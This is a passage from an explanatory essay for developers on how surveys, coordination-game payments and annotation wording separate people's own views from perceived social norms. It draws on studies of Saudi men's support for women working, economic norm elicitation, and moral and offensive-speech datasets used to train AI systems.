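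This works only if people count honestly and the added statement doesn't change how they answer the other three. It also doesn't hide a man's view if he reports 4, which shows that he agrees with every statement, or 0, which shows that he opposes women's work. Researchers therefore try to choose the other three statements so that few people will agree with all or none of them.

The list experiment put support at 80 percent, compared with 82 percent for the direct question. This gap gives a separate estimate of the error in self-reports, whereas the value surveys could measure only the difference between that error and the error in perceived norms. If the list figure is right, men overstated their own support by about 2 points and underestimated everyone else's by about 23.

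The list figure is much noisier than a direct answer because the other three statements add variation. If individual counts had a standard deviation of 0.9, a reasonable assumption for lists this short, the margin of error with some 730 men in each group would be about 9 points either way. True support could then be as low as 71 percent. In that case the direct answers would exaggerate support by a substantial 11 points, but the average guess of 57 percent would still be well below the true figure.

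Men might also have guessed low because they expected other respondents to hide their support. The researchers asked the treatment group what others truly believed, rather than how they had answered, and the guesses were nearly the same as the control group's. The remaining weakness is that the researchers ran the list experiment only on the national sample, not on the men in the Riyadh hotel, who were sitting among their neighbours.

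### What publishing the true figure did

After the Riyadh men had made their guesses, half of them saw a chart of how many in their session had agreed. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with employers. Of the men who saw the chart, 32.0 percent chose the service, compared with 23.5 percent of those who did not. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, whose sign-up rate was 21.4 percent without the chart and 33.5 percent with it. Among the overestimators, the rates were 30.9 and 28.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the pattern to expect if the men were acting on a perceived norm, although the difference between the two groups' responses to the chart was not statistically significant.

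The phone calls months later reached about three quarters of the men.

| Three to five months later | Saw no figure | Saw the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Guessed share of neighbours in favour | 43.9% | 56.6% |

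The difference in employment could be due to chance. The other differences are based on husbands' reports, and a man who has learned that his neighbours approve of working wives may be more willing to mention a job application. Bursztyn and colleagues also didn't ask the men for their own opinions again, so some may have changed their minds about women's work as well as about their neighbours.

A separate experiment did not rely on husbands. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women a one-day job, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. All the women heard that the company supported women's employment, and half also heard the 82 percent figure. Among those who heard the figure, 33 percent chose the mall job, compared with 18 percent of the others. According to the company's attendance records, 27 percent of the women who heard the figure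 turned up for the mall job, compared with 15 percent of those who didn't.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998) found similar evidence on drinking in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*. They assigned first-year students to discuss either how students misjudge one another's comfort with alcohol or how to make decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed the misperception reported drinking less than the other group. Their discussion may also have taught them that moderate answers were respectable, which would lower reported drinking even if they didn't drink less.

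Publishing the figure raised the perceived norm, but not to the published level. The Riyadh men saw numbers averaging 87 percent support for women working outside the home, and a few months later they estimated their neighbours' support at 57 percent. Some of that gap may be real, since a neighbourhood includes people unlike the men in the room. But a developer shouldn't assume that one announcement brings perceived norms into line with prevailing endorsement.

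### Which norm to report while the error lasts

Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a website about student surveys, defines the actual norm as the average of members' own attitudes and the perceived norm as what people think it is. The two cases give better reasons than this definition for preferring prevailing endorsement. Once the men in Riyadh knew the true figure, more of them acted in line with the opinion they had already given, which suggests that ignorance had been holding some of them back. A chatbot that told such a man his neighbours were evenly split would repeat his mistake to him, and the effect would show up in the next survey of perceived norms. Endorsement also seems more stable. A different survey in 2010–11 found that 79 percent of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 accepted married women working outside the home, close to the 2018 figure of 82 percent, while a single chart moved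 guesses about neighbours by 13 points.

The case for shared expectation is that the woman deciding whether to take the job at the mall will meet people who act on what they think others think. Knowing that 82 percent of young married men approve won't prepare her for a brother-in-law who also approves but objects for the sake of appearances. Telling one household the true figure also doesn't change what the neighbours believe, so the social norm, in Bicchieri's sense, would still exist.

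This is a good argument about what she needs to know, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Neither the Princeton nor the Saudi researchers observed anyone punishing a deviation, so it is an assumption that she would face disapproval. The shared expectation in Riyadh is also hard to identify, because about a quarter of the men guessed too high, and supporters and opponents disagreed by 18 points. A learner would have a clearer shared belief to report at Princeton, where men and women had the same picture of the average student.

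As in the invented firm, the choice between self-reported values and perceived norms depends on whether someone wants to know what people think or how they will react. A perceived norm also needs a note of when it was measured. Giving everyone both answers would publish the truth, as the chart and the recruiter's phone call did. If a widely used system told people that "most approve, though most underestimate how many do", it could reduce that underestimation, and the perceived norm would need to be measured again.

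### How general such errors are

Misperceptions like those at Princeton and in Riyadh are common. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that measured 434 beliefs about other people, with over a million observations. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this generous standard, more than half of respondents were correct for only 20 percent of the beliefs, and at least three quarters were wrong for over 30 percent.

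People also tended to err in the same direction. For about 80 percent of the beliefs, those who erred in the more common direction outnumbered those who erred in the other by at least three to two, and for almost half, by more than five to two. Hiring more annotators would not correct this shared error, because averaging cancels only errors that scatter evenly around the truth. It would make the estimate more precise but still wrong. Asking people about their own group helps somewhat, since they misjudged it less than other groups, although most of that evidence is about American Democrats and Republicans.

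Many of the 434 beliefs concern incomes, immigrant numbers or voting rather than approval, so the review can't be read as a count of misjudged norms. Bursztyn and Yang also acknowledge that researchers may be more likely to publish when they find a misperception. More basically, they concede that most of this literature treats people's answers about themselves as the truth, though on stigmatised subjects their answers about others may be more accurate. They cite work on social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. A man who ignored the rules might deny it and still give a fair estimate of how many of his neighbours ignored them. On such questions, a learner trained on people's answers about themselves would be the one misled.

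The review finds that corrections usually shift beliefs, but that large changes in behaviour often appear only when researchers measure it straight afterwards. The Riyadh result is better than most because the correction still affected job applications months later.

### Simulated groups

Researchers now also study these dynamics in groups of language models. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, wrote or generated 100 scenarios, such as a neighbourhood association that wants to phase out petrol leaf blowers. Each had 20 agents, all copies of one model with different instructions. Sixteen were told that they privately opposed the policy, that everyone else seemed to favour it, and that their goal was to fit in. The other four genuinely supported it. The agents gave their private views, then held a group discussion.

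Across eight models, between 64 and 94 percent of the private opponents conformed in public. When YS removed both the statement about the others and the goal of fitting in, 52 to 92 percent still conformed. YS treats this as proof that conformity emerges from the interaction. That conclusion is too strong, because a program scored each remark by keywords and counted neutral remarks as conforming, so an agent that politely weighed both sides would count as hiding its opposition. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, conformed more without the pressure (89 percent) than with it (79 percent), which is odd if the score measures a response to pressure.

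YS also asked agents from three models to estimate what percentage of the group privately opposed the policy. The correct answer was 80 percent, and the models' average estimates were 66, 49 and 42 percent. The 42 percent average is for Kimi-K2.7, but the paper also reports that only 0.1 percent of that model's agents guessed below 50 percent. The two figures can't both be right, because the average couldn't be 42 if nearly all of them guessed 50 or more.

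A simulation like this can show that a public discussion may hide a private majority even from its participants, and a developer could use it to test whether a learner trained on transcripts would mistake the public view for the private one. It can't show how often discussions hide a majority among people, because the private majority was an input and there were no matched human groups. Other work gives little reason to assume that the agents behave as people would. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, replayed 12 published experiments with ten models and found limited and inconsistent agreement with the human results. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, rebuilt Prentice and Miller's studies with simulated students and came closer to the human figures by having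 the model infer a personality and a state of mind before it answered. But models may have been trained on such a well-known paper, so matching its results is weaker evidence than predicting an unpublished result.

Oddly, the simulated groups also responded less to the truth about private opinion than to one speaker's doubts. YS had one speaker voice doubts, and counted a success if open opposition then rose by more than 30 points. With GPT-4o, this happened in 48 percent of scenarios, but in only 25 percent when the speaker instead announced that an anonymous poll had found 80 percent privately opposed. The Riyadh men signed up their wives more often after receiving similar information, though they got it from a researcher's chart and could act on it without speaking to the group.

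## Norms elicited by paying people to match one another

Bursztyn and colleagues paid men in Riyadh for accurately guessing what the other men in the room had said. Economists running laboratory experiments often pay people instead for giving the same answer as most others. Krupka and Weber (2013) introduced this method in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, and *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* describes it as arguably the most popular in current economics research. Because payment depends only on matching, the method is meant to measure a perceived norm rather than personal endorsement.

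### Rating every option

Krupka and Weber define a social norm as a collective perception of how appropriate each available action is. A norm is therefore a set of scores, one for each action, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), rather than a single rule such as "split the money equally".

They recruited 199 people from participant pools at three American universities. Each respondent read about one of two versions of a dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to divide money with an anonymous stranger. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and can give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both people start with $5, and the decider can give or take up to $5. Both versions have the same eleven possible outcomes.

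Respondents rated each of the eleven actions as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because people trying to match one another might all have picked the middle. Respondents rated several other games in the same way, and then the researchers drew one situation and one action at random. Everyone whose rating of that action matched the most common rating in the session received $5 or $10, depending on the site. Krupka and Weber calculated the norm by scoring the four ratings −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaging the scores.

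An equal split received an average rating of 0.87 in the standard version and 0.93 in the bully version. For outcomes between an equal split and keeping everything, respondents rated taking money as worse than failing to give it, even when the final amounts were the same. An outcome of $8 for the decider and $2 for the stranger averaged −0.44 if the decider had given $2 and −0.67 if she had taken $3.

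### Why someone who disagrees still reports the norm

In the invented firm, 70 of the 100 employees privately approve of leaving at closing time, but everybody believes that most colleagues disapprove. Suppose a researcher asks them all to rate leaving on time as "appropriate" or "inappropriate", and pays $5 to each employee who matches the most common rating. One employee who approves of leaving on time thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the most common rating will be "inappropriate".

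| Her rating | Chance of matching | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate (her own view) | 20% | $1 |
| Inappropriate | 80% | $4 |

Giving her own view would cost her $3 on average, so she reports the norm unless speaking her mind is worth more than that to her. If her colleagues reason the same way, all 100 answer "inappropriate" and collect the prize. A developer who saw 100 identical labels might take them for unusually reliable data, even though the payment had encouraged people to agree.

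The prize doesn't depend on what anybody privately thinks. If the employees expected one another to answer "appropriate", that answer would pay just as well. This is a coordination game, which can have several stable outcomes where nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Krupka and Weber rely on a shared norm to make one answer stand out, as a famous landmark does for two people who must meet without having agreed on a place.

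### Asking for the respondent's own view first

Bicchieri and Erte Xiao published a different design in 2009. As *Measuring norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, 2024) describes it, people first report which action they themselves consider most appropriate, and receive nothing for the answer. They then predict how others answered, and the researchers pay them for accuracy. The Riyadh study used the same order.

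In the firm, the first step would record 70 approvals if people answered honestly, and the second would record guesses averaging 40. The approvers' guess of 46 and the others' guess of 26 would both earn little, because they would now be compared with the true figure. The researcher can separate personal endorsement from the perceived norm and see that people in the firm underestimate how many of them approve. The matching method can't do this, because 100 ratings of "inappropriate" could come from a firm where 70 people approve or from one where nobody does.

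Neither design measures what people expect others to do. *Personal norms in the online public good game* (Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2021) added a question about this to the other two, using a game in which people decide how much to pay into a common pot. Bicchieri's own definition of a norm also requires that people prefer to follow it. Neither design shows whether people have that preference, since researchers would need to observe people's choices to find out.

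The weak point of the two-step design is its unpaid first step, where people may give answers that sound good, a threat Aycinena and colleagues investigated. If they do, the second step pays for predicting those answers, and an employee who knew what her colleagues really thought would lose money by reporting it. The matching method doesn't depend on people reporting their own views honestly, because it pays only for matching other respondents' answers, but respondents may still coordinate on whatever sounds good.

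### Which answer predicts what people do

Krupka and Weber tested whether their ratings predicted the choices of a different group of students, 106 of whom made the decision for real money. Among those who gave the stranger no more than half, 17 percent split the money equally in the standard version and 37 percent in the bully version. The ratings had predicted an increase, because taking money was rated worse than not giving it.

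To see how much the ratings mattered, Krupka and Weber fitted a model that gives each action a score:

score = 0.656 × (dollars kept) + 1.858 × (average appropriateness)

This is the reward-model formula extended from two options to eleven. Keeping all $10 instead of splitting equally brings in $5 more, which adds 3.28 points. In the standard version, it also lowers appropriateness from 0.87 to −0.80, which subtracts 3.10 points. Keeping everything scores 0.18 higher overall, so the model predicts that about 1.2 people will keep everything for each person who splits equally. In the bully version, the loss of appropriateness subtracts 3.40 points, and the predicted ratio falls to 0.9. The real ratios were 2 (16 to 8) in the standard version and about 0.9 (16 to 18) in the bully version. The model gets the direction right and the bully version almost exactly, but it underestimates how many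 people kept everything in the standard version.

These weights imply that people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate rather than very inappropriate. When Krupka and Weber fitted the model to an earlier experiment by Lazear and colleagues, the figure was $5.68. In that experiment, deciders could also leave with $10 before the game began, and the stranger would never hear about the game. Respondents rated this option −0.07, compared with about −0.80 for keeping $10 in the game, and most deciders took it. A learner trained only on final payoffs could not distinguish the two actions. The weights did not carry over perfectly to an experiment by List, where people divided $5 and the figure was only $2.67.

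Krupka and Weber did not separately measure personal views, so their norm ratings may have predicted behavior partly because most people agreed with those norms. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, measured both social norms and personal views. Participants rated the possible actions in four games online. In one block, they rated the actions according to "the opinion of the society" and earned €0.30 for each rating that matched the most common one. In the other, they gave their own opinion and were not paid for their ratings. About four weeks later, they came to a laboratory and played the games for money, which nobody had told them they would do.

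Personal ratings predicted choices in all four games, even after Bašić and Verrina controlled for payoffs and for what each participant believed society thought. Payoffs and perceived social norms also helped predict choices. In most comparisons, a model with both personal and social norms did better than a model with only one, even with a penalty for the extra term. In nearly all the rest, the model with only personal norms did best.

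Some participants made their choices knowing that they would later have to stand up, give their first name and read out what they had done. In this group, the weight on perceived norms rose, and the increase was significant in two of the four games and in all four combined. The weight on personal norms stayed about the same. Conduct depended more evenly on the two kinds of norm than in Warner and DeFleur's 1969 study of discrimination, where it depended mainly on what people thought society expected. A developer who wants to forecast conduct should ask about both personal and perceived norms and find out whether other people will be watching.

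Money and perceived norms helped predict choices even after accounting for participants' ratings. Bašić and Verrina argue that this would not have happened if participants had simply given high ratings to whatever they wanted to do. The link between ratings and choices also held among participants who said they remembered the first session imperfectly, which is some evidence against the explanation that they wanted to look consistent across the two sessions. The researchers could not assign personal norms at random, so a trait such as general kindness might still explain both the ratings and the choices.

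### What people expect of a language model acting for someone

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used the matching method to compare norms for people with norms for machines. For their first experiment, in September 2025, they recruited a representative sample of 1,160 people in the UK and kept 1,153 after an attention check. Each rated eleven ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person, "Participant A", chose the split, and the other half read that Participant A had delegated the task to a large language model (LLM). Participants received £0.75, plus £0.50 if they identified the most common rating of one randomly chosen split.

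The table gives some of the average ratings, with those from Krupka and Weber's standard version for comparison.

| Amount given to the stranger | Human decider, Krupka and Weber ($) | Human decider, UK (£) | LLM decider, UK (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| 2 | −0.44 | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
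| 10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The British ratings of a human decider are within 0.1 of the American ones for all eleven splits, although the two groups answered more than a decade apart. This agreement is good evidence that the method measures something stable, at least for this game.

Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both human and LLM deciders. But they rated every split from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when the LLM made it, with the largest difference (0.21) at £4. Neighbouring ratings are 0.67 apart, so this difference is equivalent to about 31 in every 100 people giving a rating one step lower. This modest change takes the average for giving £4 from slightly appropriate to just below zero.

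The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In October 2025, Niszczota and Antoniou asked a representative sample of Americans (1,505 after exclusions) how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer. The bonus was £0.40. One group read about two humans, another about an LLM making the offer, and the third about an LLM deciding whether to reject it.

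Overall, ratings for an LLM that rejected offers did not differ significantly from those for a human who did. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to machines enforcing fairness. People may still object mildly, because participants rated an LLM's rejection of the three lowest offers about 0.1 lower than a human's, though these differences were not significant after correcting for testing eleven offers.

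Participants considered it more acceptable for a human to reject a generous offer when the LLM made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a machine shouldn't be too generous with its user's money. But the appropriateness rating for rejecting an $8 offer rose only from about −0.56 to −0.41, so participants still considered rejection inappropriate.

The wording of the first experiment makes the result harder to interpret. According to the instructions, the LLM would receive the £10, and the options had the form "LLM A gets £10, Participant B gets £0". Participants may therefore have objected to a machine keeping money it has no use for, rather than to Participant A's decision to delegate. This would explain why the LLM's rating fell even for an equal split, and why nearly twice as many people considered giving away all £10 the best choice when the decider was an LLM. Explicitly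 sending the money to Participant A would test this.

It is also unclear whether people gave their own opinions or predicted other people's answers. The instructions asked for truthful answers "based on your opinions", while the bonus rewarded the most common answer. The bonus was also small. Because only one of eleven splits counted, raising the chance of a match from 20 to 80 percent was worth less than 3 pence per rating. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* (König-Kersting, 2024) reports two online experiments with more than 1,200 participants, in which ratings did not change with how prominently the instructions presented the paid matching. So the size of the bonus may not matter much, but the ratings would also have stayed the same if people had ignored the payment and given their own opinions.

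The two questions may get similar answers in a standard dictator game, but they could easily get different ones for a practice as new as handing such decisions to a language model. About 45 percent of the British participants said they used AI rarely or never, and probably few had seen anybody praised or blamed for delegating a decision like this. They may have had no shared expectation to report and assumed that others felt as they did. Asking participants for their own views first, as Bicchieri and Xiao do, would have helped to show whether they were making that assumption.

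Niszczota and Antoniou also note that their ratings don't match behavior in an earlier experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, where people rejected low offers more often, and high offers less often, when the offers came from an AI. The ratings show no difference for low offers and the opposite difference for high ones. Borthakur's participants played repeatedly, which may explain some of the mismatch, but a developer still shouldn't use the ratings to forecast how people will treat an AI negotiator.

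### Salient answers, hidden disagreement and unpaid opinions

People trying to match one another could agree for reasons unrelated to norms, for example by always ticking the first box. Krupka and Weber reply that the most common rating changed from action to action and between the two versions of the game, in ways that fit ordinary ideas of fairness. They also cite a study in which foreign-born students in the USA gave different ratings when matching American students than when matching people from their home country, so the students evidently had a particular group in mind. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that ratings did not depend on whether the respondent was a decider, a recipient or an uninvolved third party, so having a stake in the game doesn't seem to distort the ratings.

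The ratings might instead reflect what respondents expect people to do. Krupka and Weber reply that nearly everyone would then have had to expect equal splits, which were uncommon. This reply assumes that people predict one another's behaviour accurately, and they often don't. A later experiment they cite is more convincing. Respondents gave both appropriateness ratings and expectations about behaviour, and the expectations were not the main influence on the ratings.

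The most common answer can also hide disagreement. When Krupka and Weber's respondents rated giving away all $10, 43 percent chose "very appropriate" and 26 percent chose "very inappropriate". A learner trained only on the most common rating would treat this as a clear case. Researchers can publish all the ratings, and Krupka and Weber suggest that the spread might show how far people agree. But if everybody knew that a group was divided 60 to 40, everybody would report the majority's view and the spread would disappear. Scattered ratings show that people can't tell what others will answer, which is different from disagreeing about what is right. The two-step design handles this better because it pays respondents for correctly predicting, for example, that 60 of 100 people will approve.

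Researchers can't easily pay people for giving an honest personal opinion, because they have nothing to check it against. Bašić and Verrina left personal ratings unpaid for this reason. Their main evidence that people took the question seriously is that the ratings predicted how the same people divided real money a month later. Personal norms mattered just as much in a version where the experimenters could not link choices to individuals, so participants were probably not trying to impress the researchers. Some payment rules do reward people's own answers, by comparing them with everybody's predictions of what others will answer.

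## Annotators asked to judge for themselves or for others

Developers who need labels on thousands of items usually pay annotators a flat fee per item, with no bonus for matching one another, so an annotator can tell whose view to give only from the wording of the question. If the item is a rude comment under a news video, "Does this offend you?" asks for her own reaction, which is the closest thing here to a personal endorsement. "Would it offend a Republican?" asks for a perceived norm in a group she may not belong to. "What share of people would agree that it is offensive?" asks for a perceived norm among a public she has to imagine. All three questions can produce the same kind of file, with a column of comments and a column of labels.

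### Guessing how many people agree

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) assembled an early large dataset of everyday norms. They took 104,000 one-sentence situations from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums. They asked crowd workers to write rules of thumb about these situations, explaining the basics of acceptable conduct as one would to a five-year-old. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

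Workers also labelled how good or bad each rule made the action out to be, with instructions to transcribe the rule's judgement rather than give their own. They answered the question "What portion of people probably agree" by choosing under 1 percent, about 5 to 25, about 50, about 75 to 90, or over 90, but were not asked whether they agreed with the rule themselves. They also recorded how much cultural pressure they or people they knew felt about the action.

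Forbes and colleagues intended workers to express their own disagreement through their estimate of how many people agree, so one answer had to record both the worker's view and her perception of other people's views. Suppose a worker sees nothing wrong with running a blender at 5am but is sure that nearly everybody else objects. If she estimates honestly, she picks "over 90 percent" and her own view goes unrecorded. If she picks a lower figure to register her dissent, the label understates the norm she perceives, and a learner can't tell which of the two she did.

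Most of these estimates are also one person's guess, since Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 sets of labels for the 292,000 rules, about 1.25 per rule. A single guess is evidence that someone perceives a norm, but not that anyone else shares it. It is also unclear who "people" are. Forbes and colleagues limited their study to English-speaking cultures in North America, but a prompt in *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) describes ratings of rules of thumb on a similar five-step scale as guesses about the world population. A worker in Ohio could reasonably give different answers for Ohio and for the world.

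### Delphi and the objections to it

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, some of which came from Social Chemistry 101. Delphi gave short verdicts on situations that users typed in. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On unseen examples, Delphi matched the human label 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. The test examples came from the same collection as the training data, so the score measures how well Delphi reproduced the labels, not whether the labels accurately represented what people endorse.

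The public sent more than four million queries to an online demonstration, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers revealed biases and inconsistencies. The approach also faces two more fundamental objections. A program that replies "It's wrong" seems to be making a moral judgment, even if it only predicts what annotators would write, and it may reinforce the values in its data. Annotators contradict one another, so it is doubtful that their answers can provide a consistent way of making moral decisions.

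Jiang and colleagues address both questions with a defence based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed working upwards from the moral opinions of many people, and in 1971 he added principles of justice that can overrule widely held beliefs. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a descriptive model that covers only the bottom-up part, and as a first step towards a system with both. They also argue that software already makes morally loaded decisions, such as screening job applicants, so leaving models untrained in ethics has drawbacks too.

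This is a fair answer to anyone who thought Delphi was meant to settle moral questions, but it doesn't establish which opinions Delphi describes. In the Social Chemistry data, one worker wrote a rule of acceptable conduct, as if explaining it to a young child, and usually a different worker transcribed its judgement. The first worker may have believed the rule, or may have been reporting what people are supposed to think. So when Delphi labels something rude, the label could mean that most people object to it, or only that most people think others do.

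Other researchers have since used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games towards social norms and to detect unsafe dialogue, and some have examined which moral principles it learned. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) skips the special training and asks language models directly what portion of people agree. Several annotation studies have instead varied the question they ask human annotators.

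### Predicting what offends another party

In vicarious annotation, people label an item as they think another person or group would label it. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, using 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these comments, 1,110 covered news in general, 600 contained the word "gun" and 600 the word "abortion". About 20 Americans rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Weerasooriya and colleagues had to enforce this balance because 66 percent of the participants in their pilot on Amazon's MTurk were Democrats.

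Each annotator rated how offensive she found the comment and how offensive she thought members of each of the other two groups would find it. The researchers took the majority vote in each group and compared the votes using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two groups each call half the comments offensive, they will agree on 50 percent by chance, so a kappa of 0.4 means they agree on 70 percent.

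The table gives the results for the general comments. The third column compares the predictions with what the target group reported. The last column compares the predictors' own reactions with the target group's, so it shows how well a developer would do by ignoring the predictions.

| Target group | Predictors | Kappa, predictions | Kappa, predictors' own reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Independents | 0.46 | 0.43 |
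| Democrats | Republicans | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Independents predicting Democrats scored highest. Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst predictors and the least understood group, but the differences are small, and Independents predicting Republicans scored lowest. For a developer, the more important result is that asking people to imagine another party's reaction worked no better, overall, than substituting their own reactions, since both columns average 0.39.

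However, people did not just predict that others would react as they did themselves. Democrats and Independents agreed more about what would offend Republicans (0.49) than either group agreed with Republicans themselves (0.37 and 0.35). They partly shared a mistaken picture of Republicans. The pattern was extreme on abortion, where Republicans and Independents largely agreed about what would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions matched Democrats' own answers no better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). Many developers treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data, and by that test these predictions would have been among the best labels in the study.

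The results for comments about guns are harder to interpret. Nearly every comparison gave a kappa close to zero, including those between the groups' own reactions. Weerasooriya and colleagues read this as considerable disagreement over a sensitive issue. But if the groups had consistently taken opposite sides, kappa should have been clearly negative. A kappa near zero means that one group's labels are almost no help in predicting another's, which could result from careless or confused labelling as easily as from polarisation.

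### How far each group agrees with itself

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same dataset and found a different group, Democrats, to be the weakest predictors. Both rankings can be right, because the first comes from the general comments and the second from the whole collection. In the 2023 results for abortion, Democrats' predictions for Republicans and Independents scored −0.01 and −0.04, while Independents scored 0.15 for Republicans and Republicans scored 0.18 for Independents. The ranking therefore seems to depend on how many of the comments are about abortion.

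Pandita and colleagues also measured how much individuals within each group agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. For people's own reactions, alpha was 0.208 among Independents, 0.176 among Democrats and 0.139 among Republicans. They used a similar measure to compare individual predictions with the target group's individual answers.

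| Predictors | Target group | Agreement with the target group's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independents | Democrats | 0.183 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.171 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.163 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.145 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.140 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.127 |

None of these six values differed significantly from those expected for randomly formed groups. All six are low, but so is the agreement within each party. An Independent's guess about Democrats matched a Democrat's answer about as well as another Democrat's own answer did (0.183 against 0.176). Poor predictions therefore reflect disagreement within the predicted party as well as misunderstanding of opponents. Democrats barely share a single view of what is offensive that anybody could predict, and a learner trained on each party's majority vote would miss most of the variation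 in prevailing endorsement.

Pandita and colleagues suggest that a developer on a limited budget could hire slightly more Independents, who can approximate the views of both parties. They also caution that most people miss some coded insults aimed at minorities. With agreement this low, a developer who wants to know what offends Republicans should still ask Republicans, and several for each comment.

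### Whether a feature is present or a rule broken

Even questions about a person's own judgement can measure different things. Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked annotators whether each comment should be allowed on social media. Democrats and Republicans each wanted to ban only 23 percent of the general comments their group found offensive, and Independents 17 percent. A moderation system that was trained on the offence labels and deleted every comment it classed as offensive would delete roughly four to six times as many comments as the annotators wanted.

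Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared factual judgments with judgments of rule violations in a case where the two should agree. They invented four rule books, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a forum. The dog rule book, for example, excluded any dog that was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. One group of participants answered three factual questions about each photograph, including whether the dog was large, without being told about any rule. The researchers counted a violation if a participant answered yes to at least one question. Other participants read the rule book, judged whether the dog violated it, and marked which features justified their answer. Each rule book had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition.

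Participants found fewer violations when they judged directly whether the rule was broken. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. For meals, the two conditions differed significantly on 37.8 percent of the photographs.

Part of the gap could come from the counting method. If people mistakenly say yes to each factual question 10 percent of the time, an item with none of the three features will still count as a violation 1 − 0.9³ = 27 percent of the time. But participants who judged the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, which the counting method can't explain. Missing context doesn't account for the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues told a third set of participants what the judgement was about, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office, and their answers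 still differed from those of people who judged the rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. A little decision theory shows how this could work. Suppose a participant thinks there is a probability p that a dog really counts as large. Let a be the cost of wrongly condemning a dog and b the cost of missing a violation. Condemning it is better only if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means

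p > a / (a + b)

The threshold is one half if both mistakes are equally bad, and two thirds if a false accusation is twice as bad as the other mistake. In the second case, a participant who is 60 percent sure would call the dog "large" but not say it breaks the rule. The study didn't measure how bad participants considered each mistake, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits the direction of the results.

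The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the direct judgements of rule-breaking. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss was about as large as that from randomly corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For forum comments, replacing the factual labels with direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.54 percent, compared with 2.12 percent from switching to a larger model.

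Balagopalan and colleagues point out that "large" and "aggressive" are matters of opinion too, so the factual labels only look objective. They still leave open which procedure is right, and one could argue for the factual labels because they leave less room for leniency. The study also used items where at least one feature was arguably present. Ordinary photographs would include more clear cases, so the gap would probably be smaller.

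These labels measure how people apply rules that the researchers wrote. That is the right thing to measure for a system that enforces a landlord's pet code, but it doesn't show whether anybody endorsed the rules or thought that others did.

### Which values a post expresses

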